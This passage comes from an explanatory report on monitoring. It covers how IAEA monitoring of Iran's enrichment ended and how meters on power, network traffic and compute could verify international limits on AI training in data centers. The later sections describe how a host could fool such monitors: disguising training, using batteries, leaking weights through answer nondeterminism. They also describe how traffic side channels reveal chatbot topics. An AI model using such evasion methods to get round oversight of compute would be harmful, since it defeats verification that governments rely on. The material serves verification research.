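On June 12, 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. In twelve days the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, including the one where OLEM had operated. Inspectors had left OLEM in storage there three years earlier, so the bombing may have destroyed the monitor and its recordings.

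Iran then cut off the access that inspectors had kept after 2022. NDTV's *What World's Nuclear Watchdog Does And What Its Dismissal Would Mean* (2025) also reports that Iran removed monitoring devices from its centrifuge halls in June 2025. This claim is unconfirmed. If it is right, the devices must have been other equipment, because OLEM and the 27 cameras had already been removed in 2022.

Later in 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran would follow its own new internal procedures, and the two sides would review the approach to each plant (World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*). By November, the IAEA reported, Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). On November 20, the IAEA's board adopted a resolution asking for information on Iran's uranium and centrifuges.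 Iran declared the Cairo agreement "no longer valid" the same day, according to the IAEA (2026).

The UN resolutions that the 2015 deal had ended were also back in force by October 2025, so Iran had lost a second large part of what it received in return for the monitoring.

A new war began on February 28, 2026, and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In late March, Israel hit the heavy water plant at Khondab, the flow meter's old site. Al Arabiya's *Iran’s heavy water production plant no longer operational, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the IAEA found the plant was severely damaged and no longer operating.

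In June, the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Iran meanwhile refused access to the bombed sites, according to AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). In August, its atomic energy chief ruled out inspections there until the parties had an approved protocol for visiting sites in wartime (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)).

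As of November 2026, the IAEA's only inspections in Iran during the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

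The stock of highly enriched uranium was unaccounted for. The Arms Control Association thinks the uranium enriched to 60% likely survived the 2025 strikes, and the IAEA has identified tunnels at Isfahan as one place where Iran stored it. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) says the IAEA was concerned about activity at the tunnels in early February 2026. An enrichment monitor would help little here, because inspectors first need to find the containers, count them and measure what is inside.

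Iran and the Western powers blame each other for the gap. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that Grossi saw no technical reason to keep inspectors away. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim of the attacks (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

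### Why a narrow meter was no safer than a camera

OLEM posed little risk to Iran's secrets, which may have made it easier to accept in 2015 but did not prevent its removal. Iran had inspectors remove an enrichment monitor and a heavy-water flow meter in the same three days as 27 cameras, which could record people, machines and working methods.

Iran chose which monitoring devices to remove by whether it had a legal duty to accept them. Grossi said in June 2022 that "forty-something" other IAEA cameras would stay in operation. They served the ordinary safeguards agreement, which Iran still accepted as binding. A camera records far more than an enrichment monitor does, so if Iran had chosen by how much each device revealed, OLEM should have been among the last removed.

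That duty protected inspectors' regular access to the enrichment plants for more than four years after Iran stopped the voluntary measures, until attackers bombed the plants. Iran is still a party to the safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's board has found Iran in violation of it. So a binding treaty was a stronger foundation for monitoring than a political deal, but it did not preserve inspectors' access during a war.

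OLEM's sealed boxes, special paint, encryption and backup batteries make it hard to falsify readings in secret, but they cannot stop a host from openly asking inspectors to take the device away. They do force a host that wants to hide something to act openly, and in Iran's case the IAEA could warn its board within a day. Other governments still needed a way to persuade Iran to let the equipment back in, and by 2022 the United States had already reimposed its harshest sanctions.

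Withholding the readings also gave Iran something to bargain with. In February 2021, its atomic energy organization demanded the full removal of sanctions within three months in exchange for them. If a meter is narrower and more trusted, its record may be more useful to the inspecting side, and the host can demand more for it.

Two changes to the deal could have reduced the damage. First, it could have guaranteed that copies of all recordings left Iran every day, so that the agency would at least have kept everything up to the day Iran cut the connection. Iran might have refused, because it would have had less control over its information. Second, the deal could have given Iran a small benefit each month that the readings arrived. Russia's income from uranium deliveries worked roughly like that for twenty years, while Iran had lost its relief from American sanctions nearly three years before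 it stopped sharing OLEM's readings.

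## What meters could measure in an AI data center

Researchers have proposed metering three main quantities in AI data centers: the electricity the chips use, the traffic between them or across the site boundary, and the number of operations they perform. Power readings can give an upper bound on how much computing a site has done. Limiting traffic can make large training runs impractically slow while still letting the same chips answer customers' requests. Neither method requires reading the host's models or data. But most of the proposed equipment exists only as designs or small trials, and no governments are known to have used it to verify an agreement.

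### Secrets and rules

An AI data center holds thousands of specialized chips and the fast network that connects them. Developers use the chips for training, which adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. The weights are the host's most valuable secret. The largest version of Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta published, has 405 billion of them, which take up about 810 gigabytes and would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Someone who copied a secret model's weights could run it at once on suitable chips, whereas someone who stole centrifuge drawings would still have to build thousands of machines.

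Hosts would also protect the questions and documents that customers send, and their own code and training methods, which could help a rival build a similar model for less. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that by the time governments need such agreements, a model's code and weights could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Ordinary operating data is sensitive too, as it is at an enrichment plant, because a competitor who knows how busy and efficient the chips are can estimate the host's costs.

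An agreement could cap the computing that goes into any one model, usually measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers). It could instead ban large training runs at a site but allow inference there, or limit which sites may hold AI chips and how many chips they may hold. Scher and Thiergart treat a limit on training compute as a stand-in for a ban on dangerous AI development, because nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write that ban.

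| Quantity | Sensor and placement | Output | Rule it could help check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | Meter on the site's supply or on the unit that feeds each server | Watts over time | A cap on computing |
| Traffic between groups of chips | Counter or limiter on the network links | Bytes per second | A ban on large training runs |
| Traffic across the site boundary | Device that copies the signal in each cable | Digital fingerprints of the data | Whether the declared work is all the work |
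| Operations | Counters on the chips, or a calculation from power or chip-hours | FLOP | A cap on training compute |

These sensors work only at sites inspectors know about, just as OLEM recorded nothing at Fordow. To find hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips from the factory onward, because few companies can make them and a supply chain is harder to hide than a data center.

### A ceiling from electricity

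*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes ways to meter a data center's power use. A few standard electricity meters could cover the whole data center. Measuring every chip separately might require redesigned servers, with a sensor between each chip and its power supply. A compromise is to meter the unit that distributes power to each server.

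Inspectors could read the logs on site while the host's staff watched, as IAEA inspectors do. They would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They could check the power readings against the heat removed by the cooling system, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

Suppose the meters show that a computing load of 10 megawatts ran for 30 days. A megawatt is a million joules per second, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the energy is 2.6 × 10¹³ joules. The ceiling on computing is

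operations = energy × operations per joule.

At an illustrative 10¹² FLOP per joule, the site could have done at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The training of Llama 3.1 provides a more realistic efficiency. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a group of 128 Nvidia H100 chips processed 131,072 tokens, or short pieces of text, every 6.2 seconds. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per weight for each token. The useful work per chip was therefore

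6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 131,072 / (128 × 6.2) = 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

At the H100's maximum rated power of 700 watts, the speed one developer achieved works out to about 0.57 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. A ceiling has to allow for the most the chips could do. Nvidia rates the H100's peak speed at about 990 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The newer B200 reaches about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts.

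| Efficiency assumed | FLOP per joule | Ceiling for 10 MW over 30 days, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, achieved in training Llama 3.1 | 0.57 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Illustrative | 1.0 × 10¹² | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| H100, 16-bit peak | 1.4 × 10¹² | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| H100, 8-bit peak | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| B200, 8-bit peak | 4.5 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The same meter reading is consistent with ceilings on computation that differ by a factor of eight. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors who used the lowest figure would think the site needed 202 days to reach it, but B200s at their peak could reach it in 26. Inspectors would have to know which chips were in the building and assume the most efficient kind of arithmetic that the host could train with. Even a ceiling based on the rated peak may be slightly too low. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip's power use rises faster than its speed, so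 an operator might get more operations per joule by running the chips below full speed.

A meter on the whole building still gives a valid ceiling on computing, because the electricity used for cooling and other equipment only raises that ceiling. The main limitation is that the ceiling covers all computing, and a site that serves customers around the clock uses as much electricity as one that trains a forbidden model. Inspectors can therefore clear a small site from a power reading, but they need further evidence for a large one. Several small sites could also share one training run, so inspectors would have to add up the ceilings of all the sites that could work together. Scher and Thiergart suggest that even clusters of about 5,000 chips may need monitoring for this reason.

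### From a ceiling to an account

To learn how much computing a site actually did, inspectors would need its real efficiency from moment to moment. Baker and colleagues write the total as

operations = ∫ P(t) × F(t) dt,

where P is the power and F is the number of operations per joule. P is easy to measure. F depends on the kind of arithmetic, on how much data moves in and out of memory, on cooling and on wear. Meta noticed that the speed of Llama 3's training varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. A power record might therefore fit several different totals, depending on what the chips were doing.

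A simpler method is to count the hours that the chips were active and ask the host to account for them. The host declares its work, and inspectors calculate how long that work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization).

Utilization here is the share of the chip's peak speed used for operations the model requires. Baker and colleagues put it at around 50% for much AI training, but it can range from below 1% to about 90% depending on the kind of work.

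A small error in the assumed utilization can greatly distort inspectors' estimates. Suppose a host declares 10²⁵ FLOP of training on H100s. An H100's peak at 16-bit precision is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. If the chips ran at 40% utilization, the job took 7.0 million chip-hours. Inspectors who assumed 50% would account for only 5.6 million, and an honest host would appear to have hidden a fifth of its chip-hours. If the chips ran at 50% and inspectors assumed 40%, the host could hide 1.4 million chip-hours, enough for another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

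Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume high utilization, so that a host can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than expected. Less efficient hosts would then get help improving, possibly with compensation. This help would reduce false alarms, but it involves teaching a rival to use its chips better.

A chip can also perform more operations than a model needs. During training, it often repeats a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result from memory. If it performs four operations for every three that the model needs, a full count would leave a quarter of its work unexplained. Inspectors could forbid the repeats, but that would slow training. They could instead agree on an allowance for repeats, but a dishonest host could use it for something else.

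Counters built into the chips would avoid much of this estimation, but inspectors would have to trust the host's own hardware to monitor the host. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in broadly similar security features in its own and AMD's chips. Replacing insecure chips would be slow and expensive. In their example, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore also consider external sensors, which can be simpler and which engineers can add to existing chips.

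Whatever the sensor, someone has to check that the declared work is genuine. Inspectors can do this by picking random segments of a training run and repeating them on a small cluster that both sides have secured. If the results match closely enough, the segment probably took place as declared. This is the most intrusive part of the method, because the cluster needs the host's code, data and weights, even if inspectors see only whether the results match. A monitoring system based on a power meter may therefore be more intrusive than the meter itself.

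### Limits on traffic between chips

Large training runs usually need to send a lot of data between groups of chips. Each group works on its own batch of text, and after every step the groups combine their gradients, which are corrections to the model's weights. Each weight has its own gradient, so each exchange is as large as the model. In inference, each group can answer its own customers without contacting the others, and only text has to go in and out.

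Scher and Thiergart compare the data rates of training and inference for Llama 3.1, using groups of 128 H100s. In training, each group would have to send and receive 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. In inference, the same group might take in 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than in training.

Developers can train with much less communication, so Scher and Thiergart also consider a run in which groups exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100. Their proposed limit would still slow that run about a hundredfold.

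| Traffic in or out of a group of 128 chips | Per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 MB |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB |
| Text inference | 85 KB |

The host could meet this limit with slow networking equipment. Inspectors would then use visits and cameras to check that the equipment was still in place, without looking at any code. They would also need to block other routes. A hidden radio link at 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, would carry enough data for the low-communication training in the table, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that stops radio signals.

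At the limit of 125 kilobytes a second, loading the model into a group of chips would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let the host switch to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheating host could use those periods to exchange gradients between groups, but at 6.2 seconds a step, the groups would have to train separately for about 28,000 steps between exchanges. In the low-communication experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, groups trained separately for up to 500 steps.

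In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this idea in a small hardware trial, described in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). They rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips, an older Nvidia model. Their software read the servers' network counters every 15 seconds and averaged the results over five minutes. Traffic between the servers was 2 to 3 gigabytes a second in the main training runs but around 10 kilobytes a second in a test of text inference.

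Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose an alarm level of 1 megabyte a second, eight times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Inference on text, images and video stayed below it, except when the model was first loaded. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes a second, which would have broken the stricter limit. A single limit is unlikely to suit every host, and they would let a host with unusual needs negotiate its own.

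The trial used four chips, while a large training run uses thousands. The monitoring software also ran on the servers under test, where a host could alter it, much as an enrichment plant's operator could falsify a pressure signal sent to OLEM. The trial is therefore better evidence about the traffic itself than about whether a hostile host could fool a monitor.

### Fingerprints at the site boundary

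Totals of power, bytes or FLOP can't show which model a host is running or what the model is for. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that such totals are not enough to stop covert AI development. If an agreement allowed only approved models, for example, inspectors would need evidence about each piece of work. The designs that provide this evidence capture the data itself, which makes it much harder to protect the host's secrets.

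A network tap copies the signal passing through a cable. In Baker and colleagues' version, taps record random samples of the traffic between servers or individual chips, and analysts use secured computers to compare the samples with the host's declarations. Taps close to the chips capture the most data but would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Even between servers, a link can carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

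*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which data centers would install narrow-purpose verification hardware, and the governments would set up a separate data center, checked by both sides, to run private computations on the evidence. The hardware would form a digital perimeter around a group of chips and commit the host to a record of everything that crossed it. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, including training spread over many small sites and AI used by militaries and intelligence agencies.

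*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a detailed design for a gateway through which all of a data center's outside traffic would pass. The gateway would give inspectors only hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the data.

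The gateway would sit just inside the point where the data center removes the encryption from incoming traffic. Data leaving the site would go through these steps:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that the host could use for hidden messages, such as certain identification numbers. The replacements are random. Each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
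2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the host can't send a coded message through their timing.
3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends them to the inspectors over an optical fiber.
4. A splitter, a simple piece of fused glass, sends a copy of that light to the host. The host recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else has left.

The host keeps all the original data. Later, inspectors pick some of the hashes and require the host to put the matching data into a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work without showing it to them. A modest sample is enough to catch widespread lying. If the host has misreported a fraction p of the records, the chance of finding at least one false record among k random checks is

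1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 0.1% of the records false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however many records there are in total.

Unlike the BDMS, the gateway would have a built-in information barrier, and the host could check its protection more easily. A host that opens up a complex chip may miss a hidden function, but it can compare two streams of hashes itself. The working draft makes the same choice, and notes that after three decades, nuclear arms control researchers still have not built mutually trusted electronics beyond very simple chips.

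The gateway can't see what happens inside the site. It is meant to stop the host from getting the results of secret work out, and Cankaya and colleagues find that a determined host still could. AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the checks have to tolerate small differences, and a host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's answers. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens each per second could leak

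200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, one terabyte, enough for a large model's weights, would leak out in under three days. This assumes the worst case, where the host controls every answer and the chips are fully busy. The leak would shrink toward zero if the checks could reproduce each answer exactly. Recent work suggests they can if the host logs how it ran the model.

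A second weakness is that the design assumes data has no other way out of the building. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections to block such routes. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the taps at the site boundary would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center. Both estimates come from supporters of the approach, and nobody has yet tested them on a full-size site.

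### What already exists

| Proposal | Furthest stage |
|---|---|
| Power meters for a ceiling on computing | Ordinary meters exist, but agreed efficiency figures and tamper-resistant installation do not |
| Accounting for chip-hours or operations | Method on paper, with unsolved problems |
| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | Trial on two servers, and a separate prototype |
| Network taps | Early physical prototypes |
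| Gateway that sends only hashes | Design and software simulation |
| Separate data center checked by both sides | Design |

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo, an engineering company, has built a device that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays, and both Amodo and a group called Ulyssean have prototyped network taps. The gateway is less developed. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it at about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. They point out that other companies' equipment already handles similar tasks at full speed, so the low speed may be due more to the simulation than to the gateway's design.

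Parts of the technology are routinely used for other purposes. Stock exchanges tap their networks to timestamp trades precisely, and Anthropic's security measures include limits on outgoing bandwidth to make model weights harder to steal. The network owners in these cases want the devices to work, but a host under an arms control agreement might not.

Estimates differ on how soon these proposals will be ready. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think traffic limits could work with small changes to existing technology, and the trial with two servers gives this some support. The working draft calls for systems that take weeks or months to deploy. The Russian experience suggests this is optimistic, since each BDMS took 8 to 11 months to be accepted even after Russian staff had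 trained on it.

### Getting a host to accept

The steps that led Russia to accept the BDMS have partial counterparts in AI data centers, and the rehearsal at Paducah is the easiest to copy. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could develop a representative demonstration in a few months, using one inference server, one gateway and one checking server.

Governments could also practice on their own systems first. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that monitor or restrict AI chips, and suggests that governments and companies could start by using them to protect their own data centers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that occasional checks at selected sites, for example of how much computing a training run used, could grow into a formal agreement. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's trial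 tested feasibility, but a rehearsal in the Russian sense would need specialists from the future host to watch, ask questions and practice the installation.

Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, openly published designs, which they might develop together, rather than leave certification to the host alone, as in Russia. They do not say which authority would certify a device for a particular data center or what that authority would test. A host would presumably want proof that a tap or limiter wouldn't slow its service or cause failures.

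In place of Russia's 30-day crate inspections, Baker and colleagues suggest that hosts scan the devices, take apart a random sample and oversee their manufacture. Sampling protects the host less well than the inspecting side, because an inspector looking for a large secret training run needs to find only one of many false records, while a single bad device could expose the host to spying. If one device in a hundred contained a hidden transmitter, the host would have to take apart about 300 from a large batch to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one device in the whole batch contained a transmitter, the host would probably miss it. These limits are a strong argument for splitters and other parts that let the host watch everything a device sends.

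The host would control part of the gateway, the equipment that retimes the outgoing hashes, just as Russia supplied the radioactive sources for the BDMS. The inspectors' own device would check that the host had not altered the hashes.

Payment is harder to match, because no host would be selling its computing to the inspecting side. The nearest equivalent is access to chips. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and that monitoring how buyers use them could allow more sales. An importing country would gain chips and American manufacturers would gain revenue, so both would have a reason to keep the meters running. A country that could make enough advanced chips itself would gain much less, and might accept meters only if its rivals did too.

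Unlike the Iran deal, a proposal that Scher and Thiergart call offline licensing would tie the benefit to continued monitoring. Each chip would work only for a set time or amount of computing, and a regulator would renew its license if the monitoring records were in order. A host that cut off the readings would lose the use of its chips within weeks or months. But the host would also have given someone else the power to switch off its data center. Russia never had to give anyone that power over its blending plants. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

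## What power and traffic readings reveal about AI workloads

Power readings from a single AI chip can distinguish training, inference and other computing with about 97% accuracy when nobody disguises the work. Some disguises lower that accuracy sharply, but most of these also slow the training. Readings detailed enough to detect training also reveal how long each training step takes, and detailed traffic records reveal how a developer has divided a model among the chips. Coarser power readings reveal much less, but inspectors could use them only to check a cap on total computing, not a ban on training.

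### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a computer is running from outside measurements. It works on AI chips because training repeats a cycle. In each step, the chip runs the model forward on some data, works backward to calculate corrections, called gradients, and then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward part. The weight update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power during it. A large cluster also has a slower cycle, in which all the chips stop computing about once a second to exchange gradients.

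Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights each, and of 25 non-AI workloads. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. Labeling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate. The inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the token-by-token generation of answers, which loads a chip differently.

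Less frequent readings can also work if they cover more signals. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled nine built-in signals from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips in a server. The paper's counts of distinct workloads vary from 149 to 162. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

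The classifier mislabeled about 3% of the 30-second windows without training as training. There are 2,880 windows in a day, so at that rate an honest host would trigger about 88 false alarms per chip per day. Combining many windows would reduce false alarms, unless one unusual workload kept producing the same error. The host also controls the software that reads these signals, so inspectors could trust the readings only if the chips had tamper-resistant reporting, which doesn't exist yet.

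A meter on the supply to a whole site would be easier for inspectors to secure. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) and wrote software that follows the once-a-second rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute recordings, the software caught at least 96% of undisguised training and raised false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but the simulated inference was their own model, which they had not compared with real power traces. Ordinary work with a regular cycle, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, could also set off the alarm.

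### Disguised training

All these researchers also tried to disguise workloads, as a host with something to hide might. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which cut training speed by between 28% and 69% on the models for which they give figures. They tested their classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three, and it caught at least 99% of training under three of the four. The exception mixed a light form of training, which changes only a small set of added weights, into a long stream of inference. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate under that disguise was 48 to 88%. The rate rose to at least 98% once the researchers added a rule for detecting the brief dip in power during an update.

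Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which one side invented ways to disguise training and the other retrained the classifier to detect it. In the last round, the evading side could study the classifier's inner workings. Even after retraining, the classifier caught only 43 to 87% of training hidden by new disguises of this kind. On servers with several chips, it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, partly because the chips have to exchange data.

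A different approach needs no examples of cheating. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one H200 while it did only permitted work, and set an alarm for anything that looked different. The chip ran one small model, with 168 million weights, and the probe took about 200,000 readings a second over 23.4 hours. On the test day, the alarm caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically after three seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds. The alarm gave one false alert in 8.8 hours of permitted operation, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is still uncertain.

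Kimpson also tried the two versions of the classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labeled all the prompt-reading as training, and the other missed all the training that ran alongside inference at full speed. An inspector could not have known in advance which mistake to expect, so 97% accuracy on one set of recordings is weak evidence of how well a classifier will do on an unfamiliar operator's workloads.

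| What the researchers measured | Readings per second | Main result | Worst result with a disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current in one H200, 17 language models | 10 million | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | 48 to 88% caught (95% confidence interval), at least 98% with the added rule |
| Nine signals from inside nine kinds of chip | 1 | 98.2% of windows sorted correctly | 43% caught |
| Current in one H200, one small model | 200,000 | All undisguised training flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |
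| Power of a whole site (simulated) | 20 | At least 96% of training caught | 27% of five-minute recordings caught |

In the simulation, the software did worst when a host varied the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm nearly disappeared. Over a full day, it still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. The disguise also made training less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality when they tried it on a small real model.

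A battery could be a better disguise. If it charged whenever the chips paused and discharged whenever they worked, the site's power draw would look flat and training would not slow down. Data centers may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid. Inspectors could respond by putting a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself.

### What the readings give away

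Traffic records can reveal a lot about a workload without including any of the data sent. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for diagnosing slow training jobs at Huawei's cloud business, where the operator can't see how customers have set up their jobs. The system uses records of which chips sent data to which others, when, for how long and how much. From one minute of records covering 2,880 chips, it identified 19 separate training jobs. In five jobs that used 1,024 chips each, it identified with 100% accuracy which connections linked copies of the model and which linked successive parts of it. In another job of that size, it reconstructed the timing of the steps to within 0.3%.

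Nobody was trying to hide anything, and all the jobs were training jobs, so the system did not have to distinguish training from inference. The result is stronger evidence about leakage, because Jiang and colleagues worked from the outside and still recovered settings that customers keep private.

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) shows that, for standard GPT models, the architecture and the way developers divide the work determine how much data each pair of chips exchanges, and that this amount can be calculated. An analyst with detailed traffic readings could therefore rule out designs that don't fit them.

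An analyst can estimate a model's size from even a rough traffic figure and the length of a training step. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 131 gigabytes a second times 6.2 seconds a step gives about 810 gigabytes, or 405 billion weights at two bytes each. This works only if each group holds a full copy of the model and the gradients are not compressed. The step length could come from a power meter, so an analyst could combine power and traffic readings to work out the model's size, even if neither reading would be enough alone.

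Physical signals near a chip can also reveal a neural network's design. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment by Maia and colleagues, who used the magnetic field around a chip's power cables to recover the structure of neural networks. Gargiulo and Kulp cite later studies in which researchers recovered weights, and others in which they reconstructed users' text from the way some models send each token to different specialized parts. A meter on a whole site's power supply gives much less detail.

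Encrypted traffic between users and a chatbot can reveal the subject of a conversation. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as they generate it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how to infer the topic of a user's question, though not its text, from these patterns, even when the service sends several tokens at a time. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) extends this analysis to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses encrypted traffic from models running on a server with two H100 chips to identify the model, the category of the question and the task that a team of agents was working on.

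These methods need a record of individual packets from a conversation. A counter that totals the bytes on a link over five minutes combines thousands of conversations and doesn't record packet sizes or timing. A network tap at the site boundary has access to individual packets. That is a strong reason to give inspectors only hashes, released on a fixed schedule, as in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed.

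### How resolution changes accuracy and leakage

Suppose a site trains one large model. Its chips draw 10 megawatts for 0.7 seconds while they compute, then 7 megawatts for 0.3 seconds while they exchange gradients. The average draw is 9.1 megawatts, or 218 megawatt-hours a day.

| Power record | Readings per day | What inspectors could check | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every millisecond | 86.4 million | Whether a large training run is under way | Length of each step and the time lost to communication |
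| One-minute averages | 1,440 | A cap on computing, and when the load changed | When jobs start, stop or fail |
| Daily total | 1 | A cap on computing | How busy the site was that day |

A site that answered customers' questions all day at an average of 9.1 megawatts would have the same daily total. Its one-minute record might rise and fall with demand, but a site working through a large batch of documents could look as steady as a training site.

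The rhythm disappears from the record at a fairly sharp point. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the software caught nearly all training when the meter took at least two readings a second, but only a third at one reading a second. At one reading every two seconds, it did no better than chance. Averaging has a similar effect. If the power swings f times a second and each reading is an average over τ seconds, the main part of the swing shrinks to

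|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

of its true size. For a step of one second, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, and averaging over a full second leaves nothing, because every reading then covers exactly one high phase and one low one. A one-minute average leaves about 1% or less for any step between 0.7 and 2 seconds long.

Very fast readings add little accuracy. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate from about 10 million to 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. A host could reasonably object to the faster rate, since the extra detail hardly helps inspectors and might reveal other information.

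Rounding power readings hides less than it seems to. Rounded to the nearest megawatt, the example readings still swing between 10 and 7. Rounding to the nearest 10 megawatts hides the swing, because 7 also rounds up to 10. But real readings vary slightly at random, and an analyst who averages many rounded readings can often recover values finer than the rounding. Rounding a single daily total is safer, and inspectors lose almost no useful information. Rounding to the nearest 10 megawatt-hours would change the total by at most 2.3%, while the ceiling on computing can vary by a factor of eight depending on the assumed efficiency.

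Site-wide totals are more useful to both sides because they hide what individual servers are doing but still show a large training run. Suppose 10,000 chips each vary their power draw by 100 watts. If the chips work in step, as they do in training, the site's total swings by 1 megawatt. If they work independently, most of the swings cancel out and the total varies by only about 10 kilowatts. In the simulation, the software detected training even when it made up just 20% of the site's load.

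A power meter that detects training by its rhythm also measures the length of the training steps, because that is what the rhythm is. The best protection would be to keep the readings in a sealed cabinet and release only a yes-or-no alarm, like the one on Urenco's CEMO monitor. Both sides would then have to trust the software in the cabinet.

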